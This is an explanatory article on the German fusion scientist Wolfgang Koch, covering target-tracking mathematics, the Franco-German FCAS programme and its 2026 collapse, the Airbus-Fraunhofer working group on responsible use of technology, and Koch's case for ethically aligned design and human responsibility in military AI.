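# Wolfgang Koch on responsible AI in the Future Combat Air System

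## Wolfgang Koch, sensor data fusion and the Future Combat Air System

Wolfgang Koch (born 1962 in Nuremberg) is a German physicist and computer scientist who works on sensor data fusion, the mathematics of combining measurements from several sensors into one picture of a situation. He is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a defence research institute in Wachtberg near Bonn. In 2019 he and the aircraft maker Airbus set up a working group on the responsible use of new technologies in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a German, French and Spanish project for a network of crewed aircraft, drones and a shared data system. In June 2026 Germany and France dropped the joint fighter at the centre of that project. The data system, where most of Koch's research would apply, was supposed to continue.

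### Career

Koch came to defence research from theoretical physics. According to his biography on the International Society of Information Fusion website, he received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 1990 with a thesis on non-linear dynamics and ergodic theory (roughly, how moving systems behave on average over long times). He later earned a habilitation, the German qualification for university teaching, in applied computer science at Bonn. The University of Bonn lists him as "apl. Professor", a professorial title without a regular chair.

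Koch's main post is at FKIE, the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics. FKIE grew partly out of an institute for radio and mathematics that dates from 1963 and had its origins in early German work on target tracking. In an interview with Dickmann (2026) for the trade publication Driving Vision News, Koch recalled that an early guiding question at the institute was how to link different radars to produce one recognised air picture. The staff has since grown from around 80 to more than 650.

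In that June 2026 interview, Koch described the chief scientist's job as scientific representation and strategic coherence, which includes closing down research fields that do not fit. He does not run the institute; Fraunhofer (2026) announced in August that Christoph Igel would lead it jointly with Peter Martini. An undated Fraunhofer FKIE profile also lists Koch as head of the department for sensor data and information fusion.

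The IEEE, the international engineers' association, made Koch a Fellow in 2011. He was president of the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF) in 2013 and sat on its board from 2023 to 2025. ISIF still lists him as an associate editor of its magazine. Around 2012 he chaired a NATO research group on filtering and fusing information from many sources.

Koch also participates in FCAS. The Org's *Wolfgang Koch*, an entry in a directory of organisation charts, lists him as Fraunhofer's single point of contact for the project, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Greens, introduces him as an initiator and co-chair of the working group. He argues that engineers can build such a system responsibly, and his employer would help to build it. He also knows how the data processing works and where it goes wrong.

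### How tracking and fusion work

A radar receives an echo from an aircraft every few seconds. Each echo carries a position error, some echoes come from birds or rain, and sometimes the aircraft returns none. Target tracking uses these echoes to continually estimate the aircraft's position and speed, and how wrong that estimate may be. The usual approach is Bayesian. The computer stores a probability distribution over the possible positions and speeds and updates it with every measurement.

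The simplest version of the cycle, the Kalman filter, has four steps. The numbers here are illustrative and assume an aircraft flying in a straight line at 250 metres per second and a radar that measures every two seconds.

1. Predict. From the last position and speed, the filter computes where the aircraft should be now, which is 500 m further on. The pilot may have turned or accelerated in the meantime, so the uncertainty grows during the wait. Say the forecast has a standard deviation of 20 m, or a variance P of 400 m².
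2. Compare. The radar measures 530 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m (variance R = 100 m²). The gap between measurement and forecast is 30 m.
3. Weight. The share of the gap that the filter accepts is K = P / (P + R) = 400 / 500 = 0.8. A vague forecast pushes K towards 1, a poor radar towards 0.
4. Update. The new position is 500 + 0.8 × 30 = 524 m. The new variance is (1 − K) × P = 80 m², which makes a standard deviation of about 8.9 m. The next prediction starts from there.

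Fusing two sensors uses the same calculation, with a second sensor in place of the forecast. Suppose two independent sensors locate an aircraft with standard deviations of 20 m and 10 m. Each report's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, so the better sensor gets 80% of the weight and the worse one 20%. The inverse variances add up (1/400 + 1/100 = 1/80), so the combined estimate again has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9 m, which is slightly better than the 10 m of the better sensor alone.

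This depends on the two reports being independent. Suppose a drone sends its 10 m report to a fighter and also to a second aircraft, which passes it on to the fighter as its own. If the fighter's computer treats the two copies as independent reports, the formula gives √50, or about 7.1 m. But both copies contain the same error, so the true figure is still 10 m. Ten copies would lower the computed figure to 3.2 m, though they would add no new information about the aircraft being tracked.

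Fusion researchers call this fault data incest, and it also degrades later estimates. A new radar measurement with a standard deviation of 10 m should get half the weight in the next update. Because the track's variance is falsely small at 50 m², the measurement gets only a third, and the track corrects its error more slowly than it should. Trackers also discard measurements that lie too far from the forecast, on the assumption that they belong to another object. If a tracker's uncertainty is understated, it will discard some measurements of the object it is tracking.

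Engineers can prevent this error by labelling each report with its origin, so that the computer can detect copies. Or they can use a more cautious rule such as covariance intersection, which does not assume independence and would leave the figure for the doubled report at 10 m. However, the same rule would also give 10 m for the two sensors that really were independent, where the true figure is 8.9 m.

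The more aircraft share data, the more ways the same report can arrive twice. This helps explain why a fusion specialist would treat false confidence as a danger in its own right. In an essay on fusion for defence, Koch (2024) asks for reliable situation pictures and also for "insight into their deficiencies". A commander who is shown an error of 7.1 m when the true error is 10 m has a situation picture but doesn't know about this deficiency in it.

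### Koch's technical publications

Much of Koch's research deals with cases in which the simple cycle breaks down. Large objects and tight formations, for example, return several echoes at once. In a 2008 IEEE journal article on extended objects and clusters, Koch represented such a group as an ellipse. The filter estimates the ellipse's size and orientation along with its position and speed. The 2014 monograph *Tracking and Sensor Data Fusion* presents the methods in one framework, with selected applications.

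Echoes also don't identify the aircraft that produced them. Ten aircraft and ten echoes can be paired one to one in 3,628,800 ways, and allowing for false or missing echoes adds more possibilities. When two aircraft fly close together, their tracks can also merge. Koch's 2019 article on indistinguishability and antisymmetry applies an idea from quantum physics, where particles of the same kind also have no individual identity. An antisymmetric function changes sign when two particles trade places, so it must be zero wherever their states coincide. This suits aircraft, which cannot occupy the same place at the same time.

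In 2021, Stooß, Ulmke and Govaers applied adiabatic quantum computing to pairing echoes with targets and to the mathematically similar problem of assigning weapons to targets. This method searches for the best of many combinations by steering a physical system towards its lowest energy. A 2022 article by Koch surveys quantum algorithms for fusion. *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion* (Koch, 2023) cites both and discusses fusion more broadly, including algorithms, computing hardware and the people who have to use the result.

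The step from finding a target to choosing a weapon for it is therefore short, at least in theory. In *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, Koch leaves the decision whether to develop such systems to others. He writes that fusion researchers have to investigate what the systems can and cannot do and advise the people who use them.

### The Future Combat Air System

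The French and German governments decided in 2017 to develop FCAS together, and Spain joined in 2019. Florian Keisinger, writing for Airbus, and Koch described the plan on the working group's website. The new system was to operate alongside the Eurofighter and the French Rafale from 2040 and later replace them. Crewed jets would fly with remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that protect the pilots and support them in combat. A combat cloud would give everyone on a mission relevant information in real time, and open interfaces would let older aircraft join.

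The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) distinguishes the common core of FCAS, the Next Generation Weapon System, from the national FCAS programmes that each country planned around it. The core had seven pillars: the crewed fighter, the remote carriers, the combat cloud, the engine, sensors, stealth technology and a simulation environment. Dassault Aviation led for France, Airbus for Germany and Indra for Spain. Dassault also led work on the fighter.

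Airbus (2023) compares the combat cloud to Android phones. Both rely on a communications network, an operating system, and applications from different suppliers. In the combat cloud, the "phones" are fighters, drones, warships, satellites or soldiers on the ground. The comparison comes from a manufacturer and favors the product, since phone networks seldom face an opponent trying to jam them, but it helps explain why the cloud can outlast any particular aircraft.

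AI was to enter mainly through this cloud. In the 2024 essay, Koch uses the term broadly to cover decades-old autopilots and missile guidance, algorithms based on physical models, and newer algorithms that learn from data. By that definition, the tracking filter described above is AI. Koch describes using such software to fuse streams of data into a situation picture, manage sensors and communication links, and support the command of weapons and of mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The aim is to run the military cycle of observing, deciding and acting faster than people could unaided.

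In the interview with Dickmann, Koch favoured combining machine learning with physical models for this work. Learned models help where physical ones reach their limits, as with very complex signals. Where experts can already describe a process mathematically, he thinks it is usually better to use that knowledge than to learn it again from data. Defence also has little training data, and learned models become outdated without constant retraining. He added that developers must plan for certification from the outset, and that a major German drone programme had failed because its developers had not done so.

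### After the end of the joint fighter

The fighter project failed amid a long dispute between Dassault and Airbus. According to RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, neither company was comfortable moving to the project's second phase, and they did not submit bids for it. Officials and ministers found no solution in the summer and autumn of 2025. A joint statement promised for Christmas did not appear, and another attempt in April 2026 seems to have failed too.

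The two countries also wanted different aircraft. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying that the German air force had no use for a fighter designed to carry nuclear weapons and operate from carriers. Merz had also questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense for the German air force. He and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, abandoned the joint aircraft in early June 2026, and German officials announced the decision on 8 June. The whole project was priced at about €100 billion.

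Germany has not yet chosen new partners. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reports that within days of the collapse, Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and six German firms had a consortium ready, called "Team Gen 6". But the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has since ruled out a purely German fighter as too large a job for the country's industry.

That leaves Germany to either join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft is due in service in 2035, or start a new European project with Spain and probably Sweden, whose aircraft would not be ready until the early 2040s. Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*, cites a Politico report that an internal ministry paper favours the project with Sweden and Spain. He notes that the paper is not a government decision and that someone may have leaked it to strengthen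 Germany's position in talks with the GCAP countries.

Those talks ran into difficulty in November, when the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister wanted to offer Germany only observer status, with no part in the design. The Italian government denied this and called observer status a first step to full membership. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, finds the denial hard to judge. Pistorius intends to decide on a direction by the end of March 2027. hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reported on 26 November that Berlin was still exploring both routes.

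The combat cloud matters more to Koch's field than the choice of aircraft, but less has been reported about it. On the day of the announcement, a German official told AFP that the "actual core of FCAS", a "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other components, would continue as a European system (*Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*). According to the defence publisher Janes, joint work was to continue in all six pillars other than the fighter. Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* names Airbus, Thales and Indra as the companies that would continue developing the cloud, with a narrower work plan due before a Franco-German ministerial council in July.

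There were reasons for doubt from the start. A European source told Rinke that the two sides were looking for a face-saving solution in which the remaining parts would keep the FCAS name, and Rinke judged the compromise mainly symbolic. By November Linnemann was writing about FCAS as a thing of the past. The assurances about the cloud were all statements of intent made in June. Sprenger (2026) pointed out the same month, in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, that the existing FCAS contracts end in 2026.

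## The working group with Airbus and the public case for military AI

Koch's role in FCAS became partly political in early 2019. That January, FKIE and Airbus separately began initiatives on the ethics of the project, according to *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (2023) by Koch and Thomas Grohs, who was Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS. By March they had a concept paper for a joint working group. A magazine issue for an FCAS conference printed it alongside Koch's *FCAS – Herausforderungen für Sensordatenfusion und Ressourcenmanagement* (2019).

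Before the group first met, its founders had already taken positions on some of the main questions in the concept paper. They made human decision and responsibility the final criterion for the system. They also wrote that the planned data network would help armed forces obey the law of war, since better sensing makes it easier to identify combatants and predict collateral damage. Where opponents attack with autonomous weapons, they wrote, designers may have to scale the autonomy of FCAS to the threat and to human reaction times.

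That meeting took place on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, with 21 participants. They heard from Airbus, the defence ministry, a political scientist, an international lawyer and a theologian, and ended by comparing what each expected of the group. The group launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with an hour-long online discussion. Koch moderated it with Florian Keisinger, a historian who ran Airbus's campaign for FCAS. The two have led the group from the start.

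### Members and powers

The attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023), a page on the group's website, show how close the group was to the government. The defence ministry sent its FCAS project leaders and lawyers, and the foreign ministry sent arms control officials. Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the air force, came several times. Staff of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, also came several times, and its president, Bruno Kahl, came twice.

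Participants from outside government included researchers such as Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich and Anja Dahlmann, who studies arms control. Staff of political foundations, the theologians Ellen Ueberschär and Hartwig von Schubert, and the novelist Nora Bossong also took part. Airbus sent its head of FCAS as well as Grohs and Keisinger.

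Dirk Hoke, then head of Airbus's defence division, explained the selection of the working group's members in FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*. The founders first wanted people who could prepare the ground for FCAS "and ultimately make decisions", and then invited experts from foundations, universities and think tanks. Members are unpaid and answer only to their conscience.

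The group has little formal power. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's launch statement, its task was to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails. Nothing in the published texts obliges Airbus or the ministries to adopt a proposal or to explain why they rejected one. The group's influence therefore depends on whether the officials and engineers who take part bring its ideas into their own organisations.

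### The meetings from 2019 to 2023

The website lists seven meetings up to March 2023, counting the online launch. Koch and Grohs also count a digital meeting in April 2020.

FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), which covers the October 2020 meeting, contains the fullest minutes. Grohs told the meeting that there was still no ethical guideline for how far the system may take decisions away from its operator. Kahl forecast threats up to 2040, with Russia putting hard power politics ahead of moral and legal considerations. Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic military bishop, warned that full autonomy would leave nobody who felt responsible for killing. Bossong thought the pure pacifism of the 1970s and 1980s was no longer tenable and cited the genocide in Rwanda, but added that the West's record in Africa was far from spotless.

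Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, asked whether FCAS was about protection or power. The reply in the discussion was that it needed both, because defence and offence always go together.

The participants agreed to write a newspaper article, work on standards and draw up a concept for involving France and Spain. The article, FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, appeared that November with 18 signatories. Its central passage argues that FCAS would be "ineffective, and thus pointless" without a high level of automation, so the real question is how an automated decision can remain a human one. Keisinger and Koch (2020) had published almost the same sentences in the trade magazine *Wehrtechnik* a few months earlier. The joint statement therefore repeated the view of the group's founders that FCAS needs a high level of automation, though the signatories may well have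 agreed with it.

Members were more critical of specific proposals. In April 2021 Airbus engineers presented a paper that tested uses of AI in FCAS against an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) records one objection that the list was so general that it fitted Facebook just as well, and that no "ethics by design" could follow from it. The critics wanted to examine specific military cases with the pilots who would use the system. At the same meeting, the group saw a first sketch of the demonstrator, a simulation built around such a case.

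Six months later the participants questioned the demonstrator too. According to the October 2021 minutes, published by FCAS Forum (2021), they asked for a common definition of ethics, for military legal advisers with operational experience, and for an explanation of what exactly the ethical challenge in the scenario was. Some of these requests affected the agenda. In October 2022 Tassilo Singer, an expert on AI in defence at the consultancy Capgemini, spoke about translating humanitarian law into AI.

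Singer's subject raised two questions that the group did not settle. One was whether an AI system has to understand a legal rule or only produce output that conforms to it. The other was which decisions the system may make at all. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records both questions, and FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) repeats them in nearly the same words, after a further workshop on applied ethics in January 2023. The group left the second question to politics and ethics, although its members included officials and theologians.

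The group made little progress on its plan to include other European countries. In October 2020 everyone who spoke on the subject wanted to include France and Spain, and the group made this one of its two aims for 2021. Colonel Luis Villar, head of Spain's national FCAS office, became the first Spanish participant in October 2021. He said that Spain was having similar but less formal discussions and wanted a larger part in the group. But no Spanish official is on the participant lists for the next two meetings, and no French official is on any of the lists. According to the 2021 minutes, the French had their own procedures, and the Germans could only hope that the two discussions would converge.

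### After March 2023

The last meeting listed on the website took place on 31 March 2023, and its minutes are still the newest item on the front page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. Koch still spoke of the group in the present tense in a 2024 interview with the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, and said it was examining dilemmas in the deciding and acting phases of a mission.

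Janes (2020) reported at the launch that the group would last as long as the FCAS programme. Since the governments gave up the joint fighter in June 2026, the founders have published nothing about whether the group continues. One possible successor is the research programme described in Fraunhofer's undated *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, which uses much of the group's language, including "ethical and legal compliance by design". The description mentions earlier research on air combat systems but not the working group, and it contains no commitment to public minutes or outside members.

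### Independence and influence

Fraunhofer's defence institutes joined Airbus in the FCAS industrial consortium in 2019. In August 2021, Fraunhofer FKIE announced in *Explainable AI* that Airbus had contracted it and the firm DMI Solutions to build the demonstrator. Koch was therefore leading a supposedly independent group while his institute worked for the company whose project the group was examining. The arrangement was public, and it doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, but the founders had an interest in FCAS going ahead.

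Hoke was open about that interest in the joint interview with Neugebauer. He said that FCAS had to be exportable to be sustainable for industry, and that a project lasting around 20 years would be hard to carry out without public debate. A group with these founders could legitimize the project without constraining it.

At the October 2020 meeting, Spiekermann raised this worry about industry in general. She argued that companies overwhelmed by problems with data, software and suppliers look for principles "that they can sell to the press", and she doubted that lists of such principles serve ethics. Someone replied that her own method would eventually produce another such list.

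In the group's favour, it published objections to its founders' work, and 14 of the 18 people who signed the 2020 article worked for neither Airbus nor Fraunhofer. *Die Welt*, which the group's website quotes, contrasted this openness with the secrecy usual in arms projects. But the minutes seldom name the person who raised an objection, so readers usually can't tell whether it came from an arms control researcher or an Airbus engineer. The attendance lists include several people who study autonomous weapons, but no organisation that campaigns against such weapons.

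Members influenced the group's agenda and criticised the demonstrator, but it is hard to find a decision that the group changed. No published document links an FCAS requirement to one of its recommendations. In October 2021 members learned that the air force chiefs of the three countries had already approved the first common operational requirements, and the minutes record no contribution from the group.

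France's military ethics committee was narrower and less open than the German group. About 80% of its members came from the defence ministry, according to a participant in the October 2020 meeting, and the public had seen little of its work. Yet in April 2021 it published an opinion against fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the French government adopted its report as a guideline. Sauer, a member of the German group, complained in a later essay that Germany had nothing comparable, which he thought bad for its dealings with allies and for common standards in projects such as FCAS. The German group had a wider range of members but no government commitment comparable to that of the French ministry, which wanted its committee's answer and was prepared to adopt it.

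### Koch's case to the German public

The working group also gave Koch opportunities to address wider audiences. In April 2020 he and Keisinger wrote for *Behörden Spiegel*, a newspaper for public officials. A month later the public radio station Deutschlandfunk interviewed him under the title "Only people can take responsibility for something". FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* lists an op-ed he wrote with Bossong and Rieks for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which called for a European way of using AI in defence and presented the group's approach as an example. In September 2022 he spoke at a meeting on intelligent machines at a Cologne court. Färber, Singer and colleagues (2022) published the meeting's papers for lawyers.

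Speed is central to his case. Koch (2022) wrote in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary. Keisinger and Koch had already written in *Defence and responsibility*, their *Behörden Spiegel* article, that automated defence is acceptable where people would react too slowly or face too much data, provided that people set the rules and can judge whether those rules suit the mission.

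Koch's clearest example, from the 2024 *Ethics and Armed Forces* interview "If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act", is a frigate defending itself against anti-ship missiles. The missiles skim the waves and become visible so late that the frigate's defences have to assess the threat and assign weapons automatically. The commander decides beforehand whether to switch this mode on, and would not do so during the Kiel sailing festival, for example.

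The argument from speed is convincing here, because the target is a missile and any delay could kill the crew. It is less convincing for a planned attack on ground vehicles, where the attacker often has some choice of when to strike and a construction truck may look like a missile launcher. In October 2020 Koch himself asked the working group to distinguish autonomous weapons used against machines from those used against people, a distinction the slogan about machine speed leaves out.

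In the interview, Rieks and Koch also argued for military AI by pointing to Germany's opponents. Rieks said that if Germany banned AI, "our opponents would use it anyway", and that he would then have fully met his responsibility but would lose every conflict. Koch said that Chinese and Russian military research was very strong. He argued that anyone who wants to act ethically needs superior technology, and that doing without it means giving up the ability to act responsibly.

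A force that sees poorly and shoots inaccurately will kill more bystanders, whatever its intentions. In his 2024 essay for fusion researchers, Koch points out that armed forces already use missiles that find their own targets after launch. He considers it legitimate to ask whether AI-supported weapons, used responsibly by humans until the final release, should replace these missiles and reduce collateral damage. The comparison is sensible because the alternative to a new weapon is often an older, cruder one. But it depends on the new weapon being more accurate in combat, which an engineer has to demonstrate for each system.

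The war in Ukraine makes the claim about superiority harder to defend. Koch admitted in the interview that he had long expected modern algorithms to lift the fog of war and allow surgical precision, but that the transparent battlefield in Ukraine had turned out to be lethal. He concluded that responsible design was all the more urgent. A year earlier he had drawn a different lesson in *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, his contribution to an anthology on AI and the German armed forces. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, published the anthology, and many members of the working group contributed to it. Koch credited people who know what they are fighting for and who defend themselves with equipment that is inferior in number but technically "adequate". Adequacy is a lower standard than superiority, and it gives less support to a project on the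 scale of FCAS.

Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, said at the group's meeting in March 2023 that simple new technologies, used with new concepts, threaten sophisticated older ones. If he is right, a country could spend heavily on advanced aircraft and still be vulnerable to an opponent with cheap drones.

### The risk of an arms race

If each side builds faster weapons because it expects the other to do so, justifying military AI by pointing to opponents' use of it helps to bring about that use. The minutes of October 2020 offer some evidence of this. When the participants discussed whether China and Russia were working on similar technology, they heard that others were following FCAS "with great vigilance" and trying to anticipate responses to Western systems. Later that day someone remarked that an arms race could not be stopped, but Russia and China would see FCAS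 itself as a reason to build faster.

Critics on the German left have long seen European military AI as an arms build-up. Özlem Alev Demirel's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Europäischen Verteidigung* (2020), a study from the office of a left-wing member of the European Parliament, is subtitled "An autonomous arms build-up?". It begins with the 2017 victory of Google's Go program over the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which geopolitical commentators later compared to the Sputnik shock. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a study for an antimilitarist association in Tübingen, Marischka (2023) calls FCAS "the European way to militarise artificial intelligence". Koch, Rieks and Bossong had earlier advocated a European way in their op-ed.

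Political scientists are more cautious about the word "race". Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, find that the competition over AI is real but is not a classical arms race, although the arms race narrative persists. If they are right, governments have more choice than talk of an unstoppable race suggests.

The obvious reply is that Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022 regardless of what German engineers built, and that one country's restraint gives it no control over others. This is a good argument against one country giving up military AI on its own, but a weaker one against an international agreement. In the 2024 essay Koch sets aside proposals to ban AI from military systems "regardless of what is happening in reality", but there are narrower proposals that a government can support while still building FCAS. In June 2021, at the UN talks in Geneva, Germany and France jointly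 suggested that states renounce lethal weapons operating entirely outside human command and accept rules for the rest. The working group heard about this proposal that October.

The same minutes record the view that opponents' lower standards are no reason for Europeans to abandon their own. That would rule out dropping legal safeguards to keep up, but the time pressure would remain. An opponent who halves the time needed to find and attack a target leaves the defender less time to think, and the defender's natural response is to automate another step. Koch's criterion, that automation is justified where people are too slow, sets no limit on this automation.

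The argument has since become harder to distinguish from a general call for more military AI. In March 2026 the Konrad Adenauer Foundation published *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Ferdinand Gehringer had attended the working group's meeting in October 2022. The paper calls for the German armed forces to use AI actively and develop it with industry, and for a profound change of mindset in the military and the defence ministry. In presenting it, the foundation argued that only AI can repel AI-supported attacks and that war has no "second winner", but also insisted that people must remain responsible for what the systems do.

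## Koch's argument for ethically aligned design and human control

Koch argues that responsibility must limit automation, even if slow human reactions justify it. Someone must be able to answer for what a weapon does, and engineers must design the weapon to make this possible. Koch calls this ethically aligned design, in which engineers turn ethical and legal requirements into technical ones from the start of development.

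### The steps of the argument

Koch (2021), in *On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence and Information Fusion*, made the case in an IEEE magazine for aerospace engineers. Together with the papers he wrote just before and after it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool has no purpose of its own. Its purpose comes from the people who make or use it, and AI is a tool.
2. Only persons perceive consciously and will freely, so only persons can be responsible.
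3. Opponents use AI or soon will, and arms control is unlikely to stop them because the technology spreads easily and has civilian uses. Democracies therefore need AI for fighting as well as for reconnaissance.
4. The more destructive weapons become, the better the people behind them must understand what they are doing.
5. Whether they can understand it depends largely on how engineers design the system.
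6. Engineers therefore have to design for responsible use from the beginning, and armed forces have to train people for it.

Few governments would dispute that only people can be responsible. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons affirmed eleven guiding principles, one of which rules out transferring accountability to machines. Koch starts from the same idea but does not conclude, as a campaigner might, that a person should approve every attack. This is partly because of what he expects from opponents, and partly because he thinks people also exercise responsibility when they design, test and deploy a weapon.

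Koch's view of international rules has shifted. His 2020 conference paper quotes an appeal he co-wrote for globally binding standards on such systems. Koch (2021) called the hope of slowing digital warfare through arms control "honorable" but unrealistic. Koch and Keisinger (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, again wanted UN negotiations to continue, but argued that Western countries can negotiate more effectively if they have the technology themselves.

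### An example from public security

The clearest example of ethically aligned design in these papers is the 2020 paper's system for finding a person who carries radioactive material through a railway station. Radiation sensors detect the material but can't pinpoint who is carrying it, so the system also has to track people through the crowd with cameras. The aim is to do this without identifying everyone else.

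Koch's solution is to track people as if they were indistinguishable. Suppose the states x₁ to xₙ are the positions and speeds of n people, and Z is a set of measurements. If the sensors don't reveal who is who, then swapping any two people leaves the likelihood unchanged:

ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; Z) = ℓ(x₂, x₁, …, xₙ; Z)

Under fairly general assumptions, the tracker's probability distribution has the same symmetry. It contains tracks but no identities. The system collects biometric data on a person only when the radiation readings point clearly to that person's track.

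The tracker treats privacy, a legal and ethical requirement, as a mathematical property that an inspector could check. This protects privacy only within the tracker, because someone could still use the camera images to identify people. Privacy is also unusually easy to engineer, since engineers can meet the requirement by limiting the information the system has, whereas deciding whether an attack would kill too many civilians requires more information and then a judgement.

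### Responsibility, truth and goodness

Koch traces the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a judge can call on people to respond to questions about their actions. Responsibility therefore involves someone who bears it, people for whom they bear it, and an authority to whom they answer.

If a commander sends a remote carrier against a radar site beside a village, the commander, the engineers who developed the aircraft and the officials who certified it all bear responsibility. They are responsible for their own pilots and for the villagers, and they answer to superiors, courts and their own consciences. In 2020 Koch also listed God among these authorities, but his 2022 paper refers only to a "personal authority" who judges.

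To act responsibly, people must have a true picture of the situation and then make a good choice. In 2020 Koch, referring to Thomas Aquinas, defined truth as a match between the situation picture and the situation. By 2022 he required a match between the user's awareness and the situation. This definition is better for a weapon system because an exhausted operator can misread a correct display and end up with a false awareness of the situation. The 2020 paper had treated this problem separately, as "ergonomic truth".

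In the 2022 paper, Koch calls a choice good if it matches the norms. For simplicity, he limits these to the rules of engagement, the binding orders on when and how soldiers may use force. This definition fits poorly with his account of responsibility, which includes the willingness to act well when rules are missing or contradict each other. Then there may be no norm for the choice to match. The definition would also count a choice as good if it matched bad rules of engagement.

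Koch preferred norms because, he argued, a free society can require people to obey its laws but not to share the values behind them. He made this argument in 2020 against value-based engineering, which Spiekermann, who later challenged the working group, had helped to develop. He warned that talk of community values may lead to a "dictatorship of beliefs", which is a fair concern about software for an army. He also regarded the law as only an ethical minimum, so he proposed codes of conduct for companies and their suppliers, with penalties ranging from damages to the loss of contracts. The 2022 paper drops these penalties and relies on transparent criteria, certification and military education.

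### Four kinds of assistance

From this account Koch derives four things that machines should do for people:

- **Cognitive assistance** combines sensor data and other information into a situation picture.
- **Volitive assistance** turns a person's decision into the many automatic commands that aircraft, sensors and weapons need.
- **Reflective assistance** helps the user judge whether the picture is reliable. It looks for objects that don't exist, blind spots, sensors under enemy control and errors such as data incest.
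- **Normative assistance** helps the user check whether an action complies with the rules of engagement.

The 2020 paper names only cognitive and volitive assistance, although it already discusses "moral assistance" and digital legal advisers. By 2022 Koch had added reflective and normative assistance. Reflective assistance draws most on his own field, since a good tracking filter already calculates how uncertain its estimates are. Normative assistance is harder, and Koch accepts that software cannot currently apply some legal principles, such as proportionality.

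He has also changed his mind about how much of an AI system people need to understand. In 2020 he called neural networks "greedy, brittle, and opaque" and cited an experiment in which tiny changes to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon. He wanted to enclose such networks in algorithms based on explicit models, an arrangement he later called "AI in the Box". In his 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, he still considered explainability essential for critical components.

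By 2024 Koch and Keisinger thought the demand that AI be fundamentally explainable was well-intentioned but technically impossible to meet, because even model-based algorithms become too complex to follow fully. They pointed out that people work responsibly with hunting dogs, horses and colleagues without knowing exactly what goes on inside them, and suggested that trained soldiers could learn to do the same with AI.

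The comparison is helpful, but a handler gets to know one dog over years and sees at once when it makes a mistake. An operator may never learn whether a destroyed vehicle was really a missile launcher, and the next software update may change how the system behaves.

### Ethics, ethos and morality

Koch also distinguishes digital ethics, ethos and morality. Digital ethics is theoretical reflection on right decisions in using AI. Digital ethos is the attitude of the people who make those decisions. Digital morality consists of concrete guidelines, which apply to research and procurement as well as to combat. For the remote carrier, whether software should propose targets at all is a question of ethics. An operator's habit of doubting its proposals belongs to ethos, and an instruction to check every proposal against a second sensor belongs to morality.

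The distinction shows that a code of conduct is useless if nobody has the character to follow it. In 2022 Koch recommended the classical virtues of prudence, justice, bravery and temperance, and wondered whether the soldier's oath could be renewed in the spirit of the Hippocratic oath. In *Who Decides What to Do*, Koch and Matter (2024) again combine soldierly virtues with systems engineering, and place more weight on philosophy. The difference between natural beings and artificial things was the subject of an appendix in 2020, but Koch and Matter now argue that meaningful reflection on military decisions requires a concept of the human being that includes this difference.

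### Bacon, Baudissin and Innere Führung

Koch uses the English philosopher Francis Bacon mainly as a warning. In Koch's view, the modern project begins with Bacon's statement that knowledge is power, and AI weapons show where that project can go wrong. In his essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch wants to complement technical knowledge with ethical knowledge of human nature and its purpose. He takes this idea partly from Pope Benedict XVI, who told the German parliament in 2011 that there is an "ecology of man".

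Wolf von Baudissin, a general who shaped the West German armed forces in the 1950s, is more important to Koch's argument. Baudissin feared that a soldier without moral commitments would become "a mere functionary of violence". He also welcomed automation because it would free people for work that suits human beings. Koch adopts both views and holds that AI should relieve commanders of routine tasks so that they can concentrate on understanding and deciding.

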